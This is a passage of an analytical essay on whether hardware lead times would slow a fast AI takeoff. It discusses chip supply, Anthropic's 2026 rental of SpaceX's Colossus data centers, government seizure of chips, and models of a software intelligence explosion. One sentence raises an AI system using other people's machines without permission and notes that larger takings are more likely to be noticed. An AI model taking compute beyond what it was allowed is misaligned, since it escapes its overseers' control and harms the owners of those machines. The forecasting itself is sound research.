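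The report's growth figures are less consistent. Its summary of the evidence gives 125-fold as the amount training runs could grow by 2030 without hitting hard limits. Elsewhere, it gives a figure of about 3,000-fold by 2030 if the fivefold annual trend continues. If the 125-fold figure covers the same period, growth would slow considerably, from fivefold to about 2.6-fold a year.

*Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* estimates that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data center capacity that companies worldwide plan to open by 2030. This would be a serious problem for the affected developers, but most of the capacity would still arrive on time.

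The Safety Report and Epoch AI's forecast conflict less than they seem to, because the report covers training runs while the forecast mainly covers a developer's total stock of chips. A developer can enlarge its training runs for a while by giving them a larger share of the chips it already has. Epoch AI expected this to let training runs keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

Neither forecast suggests that a developer could suddenly speed up, since suppliers already need nearly all their capacity to sustain the current growth.

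### When steady growth is too slow

Even if the supply of hardware grows quickly, it may still grow too late for a fast takeoff. Burtsev illustrates this with a model of the period between artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more capable. In the model, a developer can deploy a new level of capability only when it has enough computing power to run it.

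Burtsev assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much effective computing power as AGI. Let *F* be the computing power available when the software for AGI is ready, divided by what AGI needs. From Burtsev's equations, the time until there is enough hardware for ASI is:

**Years = ln(100 ÷ F) ÷ growth rate**

Burtsev sets the growth rate at 0.25, equivalent to about 28% a year. The hardware is then ready after about 10 years if *F* is 8, and after almost 16 if *F* is 2. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the software takes about 12 years to get from AGI to ASI, so hardware causes no delay if *F* is 8 but adds about four years if *F* is 2.

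AI hardware is growing much faster than that. Epoch AI reports that world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, a continuous growth rate of about 0.96 a year. At that rate, the hardware would be ready in 2.6 to 4.1 years, well before the software. But Burtsev also describes a scenario in which the software takes less than half a year. In that case, the developer would wait two to four years for hardware, even at today's growth rate.

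All these inputs are illustrative, and the 100-fold requirement is the most doubtful. If better software reduced it to less than *F*, the developer wouldn't have to wait.

### Emergency spending, early permits and prefabrication

A government could try to shorten the wait with a crash program. Epoch AI considers an "AI Manhattan Project" but says there is little evidence on how much time extra money would save. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, but it already had the chips and an empty factory. A government could also give one developer priority for chips, turbines and grid connections. Under the accounting rule, most of that would count as R(t), because the developer would get equipment that suppliers had meant for someone else.

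If an emergency program in the tenfold example cut the time for new sites with their own power from 24 months to 12, and suppliers found enough chips for them, the developer's stock in month 12 would be 4.5 instead of 2.2, but its stock in month 6 would still be 1.5.

Increasing total supply would take longer. A government could promise to buy TSMC's extra output, which would remove the company's main reason for not building plants ahead of demand. But a refit would still take about two years, so such a program would work much better if it started before a breakthrough.

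Early permitting uses the same idea at a much lower cost. A developer can apply for permits and reserve power before it has funding for the data center, so it has less to do after the final decision. This could save years on some projects. Epoch AI notes that reviews under the US National Environmental Policy Act averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, although it expects them to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate.

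Anthropic got a similar benefit by using data centers from several developers that had already secured land, permits and large power connections. The cloud company Fluidstack leases these data centers for Anthropic. One of the sites is Lake Mariner in New York, which Anthropic shares with another customer. Epoch AI estimates that Lake Mariner grew from 20,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 110,000 at the end of May 2026.

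A developer could go further and keep several sites ready for an emergency, with power but no chips. This would cost much less than the chips, but utilities increasingly charge for unused connections or give them to someone else.

Prefabrication saves time because a factory can make parts of the data center while workers are still preparing the land. But this helps only if the building is the slowest part of the project. Meta's tents in Ohio went up in a few months, but some then had to wait for a gas plant. Prefabricated power equipment, such as Bloom's fuel cells, could save more time at a site like that, until orders exceed what the factory can make.

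### AI-directed design, construction and robots

AI could help with most of these steps by designing buildings, preparing permit applications, scheduling deliveries and eventually directing construction robots. Epoch AI calls such effects very speculative and doesn't expect lead times to fall enough to prevent a slowdown.

The early gains could be small, as the refit of a chip plant shows. A refit takes two years. The machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, which leaves 6 to 12 months to install them and raise the share of chips that work. If AI halved the time spent on installation and raising that share, it would save three to six months. To save more, AI would also have to speed up production at ASML and its suppliers.

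Construction robots also have a lead time. A developer that wanted a million of them would first need factories to make them, and people would have to build the first factories.

These limits apply to the early stages, when AI is speeding up an industry that people built. Davidson and colleagues consider what happens later, if AI takes over all the work of improving itself. They describe three feedback loops, in which better AI leads to better software, better chips or more chips, and this in turn produces better AI:

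| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 to 13 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt plants and make the new chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
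| Chip production | Building and running chip plants, including mining the materials | Years to build new plants | 80% | 5 factors of ten, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

The fourth column gives the chance that progress accelerates when each loop runs by itself. Progress accelerates if doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubles its output, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. When the loops work together, the chance rises to 75% for software and chip technology, and to 90% for all three. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and Davidson and colleagues call them very rough.

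The feedback loops that are more likely to accelerate also take longer to start. The software loop starts first because researchers can automate and test the work entirely on computers. Chip technology is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice and many experiments need physical equipment. Automating chip production also requires advanced robots.

### How quickly better chips could arrive

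The chip-technology loop could shorten the hardware delay without new plants. Davidson and colleagues say that a plant can start making a new chip design within weeks, but that making as many chips as the world already has would take about 12 months. World capacity has recently been doubling about every nine months, a little faster than that estimate implies.

A month's chip production now adds about 8% to the world's AI computing capacity. If a better chip design did ten times as much computing for the same factory time, it would add about 80%. Davidson and colleagues think improvements of about a hundredfold are possible with the current type of chip technology, so a tenfold gain may be possible.

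The first servers with the new chip would still arrive about half a year after production began, and designing it now takes two or three years. Engineers do much of this design work on computers, so AI might shorten it a lot. The new chips would also need memory that could keep up with them. Even so, designing a new chip seems the most plausible way for AI to weaken the hardware limit within about a year.

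The production loop starts slowly but could eventually become extremely fast. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Davidson and colleagues note that the number of fruit flies, and therefore of fruit fly brains, can double in about a day under good conditions. They think AI computing power could conceivably double every few days at some point. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and growing one doesn't require EUV machines. The comparison is evidence that very fast growth may be physically possible, but it is of little use for estimating how soon the first robot-built chip plant could open.

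These delays lead Davidson and colleagues to consider a takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely. They describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology aren't enough to make progress accelerate. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as AI and robots expand chip production.
- In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by about three factors of ten and then stalls. Hardware takes over later, slowly at first.
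- In the rapid scenario, software improves by at least six factors of ten within months. The resulting AI is good enough to shorten the hardware delays before software progress slows down.

Ordinary lead times would set the pace in the first scenario and cause a long pause in the second. In the third, they would matter only for the first few months, because after that the AI could design chips and build plants much faster than people can.

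## Adding computing power without building: renting, buying and reassigning hardware

Long lead times matter much less to a developer that can take over machines that are already running, because these need no new building, grid connection or chip order. This is the main objection to the second step of the lead-time argument. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a good test of it, because customers suddenly wanted far more computing power than the company had ordered.

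### Anthropic's shortage and the rental of Colossus 1

Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company's revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "too hard to handle". The headline overstates the growth within the quarter. Epoch AI reports that annualized revenue rose roughly threefold during the quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion, which would compound to about 80-fold if repeated for four quarters. Even so, computing power ran short, and customers complained about stricter usage limits.

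Amodei explained in February why he didn't order more computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that a developer has to build or reserve a data center one to two years before it can use it, so it has to guess its future revenue. Amodei said that if Anthropic committed $1 trillion to computing and its revenue was only $800 billion, it would unavoidably go bankrupt. A developer this cautious will sometimes order too little, and the quickest remedy then is to use another company's hardware.

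On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives its size as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, all available within the month. xAI had needed about ten months to get 200,000 chips running there, which was unusually fast.

The owner had spare machines. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* quotes Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook as saying that users of xAI's Grok models had never used all of Colossus 1's capacity. Axios also cites a report that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though inefficient software could explain part of that. Willison (2026) reports in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk said SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Axios doubts that Musk would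 have rented out the machines if his own models had been as popular as Anthropic's.

### The SpaceX contracts

Anthropic soon took part of Colossus 2 as well, and the two companies changed their terms several times. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares what SpaceX disclosed in June with what Anthropic disclosed in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public:

| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
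|---|---|---|
| Hardware | About 325,000 GPUs | Not given |
| Price at full capacity | $1.25 billion a month | About $3.1 billion a month |
| Total to 2029 | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Either company can give notice. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that Musk said his side asked for a short-term deal because "we might need the compute back at some point". He also claimed a right to take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Under the October terms, SpaceX could recover all the machines by the end of May 2027.

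A developer that depends on rented chips could therefore lose them just as they become most valuable. This weakness matters over a year or two, but it gives little protection against a fast takeoff. A developer that had a breakthrough in November 2026 could have kept the SpaceX machines for at least five months, which is longer than a takeoff of days or weeks would require.

Renting computing power short-term is also expensive. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the other 105,000 or so GPUs in the June agreement were Nvidia GB200s, which are worth about 2.5 H100s each, the agreement covered roughly 570,000 H100-equivalents at about $3 an hour each. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 in 2024.

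*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's amended filing in which the company reports receiving $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, at a significantly higher price than comparable long-term computing. That was half of its total spending on computing and infrastructure, which rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third.

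As a result, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Charges related to matching employees' donations also contributed.

The filing doesn't name the supplier of this short-term computing, but SpaceX probably supplied most of it. In the same quarter, SpaceX received about the same amount, $5.0 billion, from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

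### Leases that have not begun

Anthropic intends to replace its short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity, but most of that capacity doesn't exist yet. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the value of leases the company had signed but not yet begun grew from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion in June 2026. Those leases start between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic normally arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so even with a severe shortage and a great deal of money, it still faced ordinary lead times for most of what it needed.

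By November, Anthropic's commitments of all kinds came to about $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was conditional or could be cancelled. Some suppliers still need financing, buildings or regulatory approval. A $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, for example, ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027, so the uncertainty mainly affects later years.

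### How much of Anthropic's growth came from other companies' machines

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing stock grew from 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million at the end of 2025, with a range of 842,000 to 1.72 million for the 2025 figure. The 2025 estimate relies heavily on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Quartz (2026) reports that the memo described Anthropic as short of computing power, so OpenAI had a reason to choose a low number.

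For the end of 2026, Epoch AI cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a projection from Measured AI that gives 5. Chips also do more computing per watt each year, and Epoch AI expects computing power at both Anthropic and OpenAI to grow about fourfold. Anthropic would then finish the year with about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, an increase of about 3.6 million. The SpaceX machines account for part of that:

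| Hardware taken over from SpaceX | H100-equivalents | Share of the 2026 increase |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 only | 300,000 | 8% |
| June agreement | 570,000 | 16% |
| October agreement, if the June price still applied | 1.4 million | 39% |

The figure in the last row is probably too high. The two Memphis sites together had only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in June, and SpaceX needs some of them for its own models and for Google, which has also rented capacity there. A higher price therefore probably explains part of the increase in the monthly payment, although SpaceX is also adding chips.

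At the June price, the third-quarter payments would have paid for an average of about 750,000 H100-equivalents, or a fifth of the year's increase. More SpaceX capacity was due by December, so between a fifth and a third of the increase seems a reasonable estimate for the whole year. Some of these chips were new rather than already running, but they count as transferred under the accounting rule because SpaceX had obtained them first.

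The effect at the time of the first rental was smaller. If Anthropic's stock grew evenly through the year, it had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents in early May, and Colossus 1 added about 16%. At fourfold annual growth, Anthropic would have added that much in a little over five weeks without the rental. The rental more than doubled Anthropic's growth for one month. That was very useful to its customers but far from the tenfold jump of a sudden-takeover scenario.

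Anthropic wanted only enough hardware to serve its customers at a profit. A developer that saw a chance to dominate its rivals might bid much more. How much it could add would then depend on how much hardware was available to take over.

### The ceiling on transfers

A developer's present share of the world's chips limits how far it can multiply its stock by taking over machines:

**Largest possible increase = 1 ÷ share of the world's AI chips**

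The table applies this to the International AI Safety Report's range for a single company's share, 10 to 40%, and gives the time that ordinary growth of 3.3-fold a year would take to produce each increase:

| Share at the start | Increase from taking all the rest | Equivalent growth | Increase from taking a tenth of the rest | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 1.9 years | 1.9-fold | 6 months |
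| 20% | 5-fold | 1.3 years | 1.4-fold | 3 months |
| 40% | 2.5-fold | 0.8 years | 1.15-fold | 6 weeks |

At the past year's slower growth rate of 2.6-fold, taking all the rest of the world's computing power would equal 1.0 to 2.4 years of growth. A developer could do this only once, and afterward its computing power could grow no faster than the world's.

These figures don't prove the lead-time argument. A developer that gained almost two years of growth in a month would have the kind of surge the argument rules out. The limit is even looser for most leading developers, because they use a smaller share of the world's chips than the largest owners hold.

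Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 996,000 and SpaceXAI 615,000. About 16 million were in operation worldwide, so each of these developers was using between 4% and 11% of the total. Taking over all the rest would increase OpenAI's computing power about 9-fold and SpaceXAI's about 26-fold. A developer's actual gain would depend on how much of that hardware it could get and use.

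A developer that obtained all of the world's AI computing capacity couldn't use all of it well. Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of that capacity, and most of the rest comes from chips that need different software. For example, about three quarters of Google's computing capacity comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. If a developer held a tenth of the world total, all of it Nvidia chips, and its software ran only on those chips, it could increase its usable capacity at most a little over sixfold.

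Anthropic is better prepared than most, because its software can assign work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told investors this software took years of significant investment to build. A rival that started building such software after a breakthrough would be late, unless its AI could write it much faster.

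Chips also differ in where they are and how well they are connected. A large training run needs very fast links among thousands of chips because they constantly exchange results. At the end of 2025, only a small part of the world's capacity was in the largest data centers. A developer that took over the rest would have many separate clusters, some with several kinds of chip. Even Colossus 1 has three kinds, the H100, H200 and GB200, according to TechInformed. The combined clusters would be much better for running copies of a finished model, or for many small experiments, than for one enormous training run.

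### Why owners would refuse

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI chips, and several build AI models that compete with their customers' models. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn about its business from the computing it orders. A developer with a secret breakthrough would therefore give its rivals a strong hint if it asked to rent all their spare machines.

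The breakthrough would also make those machines more valuable to their owners. SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 when it had little use for it, and kept the right to take it back. If Anthropic had announced that each chip could now do the work of several researchers, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to keep the chips and try to copy the method. Personal relations matter too. Musk was suing OpenAI when he made the deal with Anthropic, so he would probably have been less willing to help OpenAI.

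Demand on a much smaller scale has already affected the market. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and thinks purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. A buyer that wants most of the supply also has to wait for other customers' contracts to end or pay those customers to leave.

Google DeepMind could avoid much of this because its parent company already owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, about 2.5 times what DeepMind used. If Google gave DeepMind all of that capacity, the lab would gain about nine months of growth at the 3.3-fold rate without needing a rival's agreement.

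Reassigning Google's chips from their current uses to AI development would be very costly. Google says about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers such as Anthropic as well as businesses using Google's own Gemini models. Much of the rest supports advertising, search and recommendations. Breaking the cloud contracts would invite lawsuits, and cutting the internal uses would damage the business that pays for the chips. But a company that believed it was weeks away from superintelligence might accept both, so a surge from reassigned chips seems more plausible than one in which a developer rents the same amount of computing from its rivals.

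A developer or an AI system could also use other people's machines without permission, but the more computing power it took, the more likely the owners would be to notice.

### Whether a developer could pay

Renting all the AI chips a developer doesn't already hold would cost far more than any AI company earns. World capacity in late 2026 is probably about 42 million H100-equivalents, if the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025 grew 2.6-fold. A developer that held a tenth of this capacity and rented the rest at $3 an hour per H100-equivalent would pay almost $1 trillion a year, even if its demand did not raise prices. By comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year.

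Doubling one developer's computing power is more realistic but still very expensive. Renting another 4.8 million H100-equivalents at the same price would cost Anthropic about $126 billion a year, nearly twice its annualized revenue.

Epoch AI concludes from the loans behind Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing at the leading developers. Google promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on the data centers if Fluidstack stopped paying rent. Broadcom made a similar promise for the chips. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first in a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

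This is good evidence about planned construction but much weaker evidence about a sudden rental, because lenders accepted buildings and chips as security. A developer that rents machines for six months has nothing for a lender to seize, so it has to pay from its revenue or persuade shareholders to put in more money, while still covering its other bills.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic must make many of its computing payments whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their spending with little or no notice. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage.

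Loans may also be harder to get than when Anthropic arranged its data centers. Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. His claim needs better evidence, because he rents out computing himself and benefits if customers think they have few alternatives. But Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late, or not at all, if that financing became unavailable or more expensive.

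A breakthrough could change these sums if the developer could sell the results quickly or convince investors that it soon would. It would have to disclose enough to persuade those investors, and the chip owners would probably hear about it too. Google and Microsoft wouldn't need to convince outsiders first, because they have much larger incomes from other businesses.

### Moving chips from customers to research

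A developer can move its own chips from serving customers to research much faster than it can rent more, because it needs no seller. For chips it controls directly, the change might take only days. The lead-time argument already allows for this increase in research computing power, which would be small anyway because research already uses a large share of a leading developer's chips.

Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and customers in 2025, so moving all of the customers' share to research could at most have doubled its research computing. That equals six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. Anthropic had less to gain. Parekh reports that it expected to spend more than twice as much on training as on inference in 2026. If its chips are divided the same way, research already has at least two thirds of them, and reassigning the rest would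 give research at most 1.5 times as much computing, or about three and a half months of growth.

In practice a developer would gain less. Some customers use its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may not control the chips that serve those customers. These chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Other chips may be in the wrong place or lack the connections that a large training run needs, but they would still work for smaller experiments.

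The developer would also lose the money that pays for the chips. Parekh cites estimates that a Louisiana site with 245 megawatts of usable computing could earn Anthropic $1.3 billion a month from customers, compared with about $200 million for leasing the chips. At that rate, each gigawatt that Anthropic moved to research would cost it more than $5 billion a month in revenue. The estimate assumes strong demand, but even half that loss would be large. In June 2026, Anthropic also had contracts to provide customers with about $10.8 billion of future services, and it has been encouraging businesses to sign multi-year agreements.

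Developers can withdraw services quickly if they are willing to upset customers. The night before the Colossus 1 announcement, xAI told customers that it would retire several Grok models on May 15, less than two weeks later. Willison, a software developer who follows the industry, wondered whether those models had been running at Colossus 1. One user complained of having just spent time and money moving to a model that was now being retired. A developer that expected to dominate its rivals within a month probably wouldn't worry much about such complaints.

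### Mergers

A merger between two developers would less than double the larger one's computing stock. If OpenAI had merged with Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, the combined company would have had 1.9 times OpenAI's computing power. If all five leading developers had merged, they would have had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 3.5 times OpenAI's stock and 38% of the world total.

Competition authorities would almost certainly examine a merger of two leading developers, and a full investigation can take a year or more. The two companies would have to keep operating separately in the meantime. They could cooperate sooner through a rental agreement, as Anthropic and SpaceX did, but the hardware's owner would have to agree.

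OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A company that bought either one would mainly get contracts with cloud providers, and those providers might have the right to object to a new owner. Buying a cloud company would bring chips, but other customers would already be using most of them.

The large AI mergers of 2026 haven't combined the computing hardware of two leading developers. SpaceX bought xAI in February and later agreed to a merger with Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A rival that thinks it can still win has little reason to sell, and one that knows another developer has a decisive breakthrough would ask for a very high price.

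### Government direction of private hardware

A government could override a rival's refusal to provide chips. Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world's AI computing capacity to five cloud companies, all of them American. If the US government gave all their chips to a developer that had been using a tenth of the world's capacity, the developer's computing power would grow about sevenfold, equivalent to more than a year and a half of growth at the 3.3-fold annual rate. Sevenfold is an upper limit because some of those chips are in other countries, and hospitals, banks and government agencies depend on the same companies' data centers.

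The Defense Production Act gives the US government some of the power it would need to reassign chips. Under the Act, the president can require companies to put defense contracts ahead of other work and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. It is unclear whether this would cover giving most of the country's AI chips to one private developer, and the chips' owners would surely go to court.

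Companies that challenged a government seizure of their chips in court would have a precedent in their favor. President Harry Truman seized most US steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. But Congress had not authorized that seizure, and it could pass a law authorizing the seizure of AI chips. Even if the government eventually lost, two months would be enough time for a fast takeoff.

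Practical problems might cause more delay than the law. Engineers at rival companies would have to help the favored developer use their data centers, and the developer would need software for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Colossus 1 shows that a willing owner can hand over a large data center within a month, but an unwilling one could take much longer.

Officials would also have to believe in the breakthrough before they acted, and agree on which developer to support. A government could move much faster if it had already signed standby contracts with the cloud companies, tested the software on their chips and decided which services to shut down first.

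## Software progress while hardware stays fixed

A developer that can't get more chips in time can still write better software for the chips it has. If AI does most of that work, each improvement also gives the developer more or better AI researchers, so the next improvement might come sooner. If progress accelerates this way without more hardware, it is called a *software-driven intelligence explosion*. If lead times do prevent developers from adding hardware quickly, this is the main way one of them could still pull far ahead of the others within months.

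### How AI research could speed itself up

Part of this feedback loop is already running. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But more AI labor doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easier improvements first and the later ones take more work.

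The balance depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If twice as many researchers also get through twice as much work, the outcome depends on *r* as follows:

- When *r* is 0.5, the next doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the last one. The workforce is only twice as large, so the doubling takes twice as long, and progress fades.
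- When *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research and therefore the same amount of time.
- When *r* is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research. It arrives in about 70% of the time, and each later doubling is faster again.

Chan and colleagues express this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

*A* is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labor. *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, which gives:

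**Growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)**

Here *c* is a constant. The growth rate rises as the software improves if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

### From today's pace to ten times faster

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from the history of three subfields of AI research. These estimates are very uncertain. Of the three, only the language-model estimate, which is the most relevant, has a 90% interval entirely above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the central estimates for language models (1.89) and computer vision (1.26), along with an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

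Chan and colleagues use averages from the three subfields, 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The pace of progress rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. The first takes 4.5 months, which is how long training efficiency has recently taken to double, and nine doublings take:

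**4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months**

After about a year and a half, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks. The calculation assumes that *r* stays the same and that nothing else, including computing power and data, limits progress.

The value of *λ* is more doubtful than the value of *r*. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6. With that value and the same *r*, the pace of progress would take about three years to rise tenfold. However, this calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the immediate jump that a much larger workforce could bring.

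Chan and colleagues also warn that *r* might be lower on fixed hardware than in the past. Computing power grew rapidly during the period these estimates cover, and some advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in large training runs. A developer whose hardware had stopped growing might find fewer such advances. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use, and including them would raise *r*.

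### The objection that experiments need chips

AI researchers learn mostly by training models with proposed changes and seeing whether they do better. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, many might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

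Tom Davidson, one of the authors of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a formula that economists normally apply to workers and machines, the constant-elasticity production function:

**Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

- *Y* is the pace of software progress.
- *K* is the computing power available for experiments.
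- *L* is research labor, whether human or AI.
- *α* is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1.
- *ρ* measures how easily labor and computing power can replace each other.

*Y*, *K* and *L* are multiples of their present levels, so each starts at 1. When *ρ* is 1, labor and computing power are interchangeable. When *ρ* is negative, each is of limited use without the other. Economists often give the *elasticity of substitution*, 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*), instead of *ρ*. It is below 1 when *ρ* is negative.

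The formula implies a speed limit when hardware is fixed and *ρ* is negative. Fixed hardware keeps *K* at 1, so the first term in the brackets stays at *α*. As labor grows without limit, *L^ρ* shrinks toward zero and the second term disappears. That leaves:

**Highest possible pace = α^(1/ρ)**

With equal weights, *α* is 0.5. The highest pace is then 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's, if *ρ* is −0.2. It is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6 times today's, if *ρ* is −0.4. The approach to these ceilings looks like this:

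| Research labor (today = 1) | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to a *ρ* of about −0.4, to argue that a software explosion would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson reports that economic estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100.

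Even a low ceiling could matter in a race between developers. At 5.7 times today's pace, a year's worth of software progress takes about nine weeks, and at 32 times it takes 11 days. But a developer couldn't keep up either pace for long, because improvements would keep getting harder to find and adding researchers would no longer make up for it.

The equal weights are also only an assumption, and the ceiling is very sensitive to them. If *ρ* is −0.2, lowering the weight on computing power to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410, while raising it to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 6.

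### Whether AI research is like manufacturing

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher *ρ* in AI research than in a factory. The factory estimates usually come from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually find ways to make better use of plentiful labor. AI systems that think quickly might reorganize research in this way within days or weeks.

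This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of *ρ*, but weaker evidence that the true value is close to zero. New ways of doing research also need testing, and some tests would need chips.

The factory estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Better researchers can get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments, but eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

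Davidson points out that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. So the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't.

Davidson argues that software progress doesn't depend on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which a skeptic might consider the only useful ones. Davidson's evidence is that the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress didn't slow. This is a strong argument, but research computing as a whole grew enormously in those years, so developers could run many more small and medium-sized experiments. On fixed hardware, they could run more only by using computing power more efficiently.

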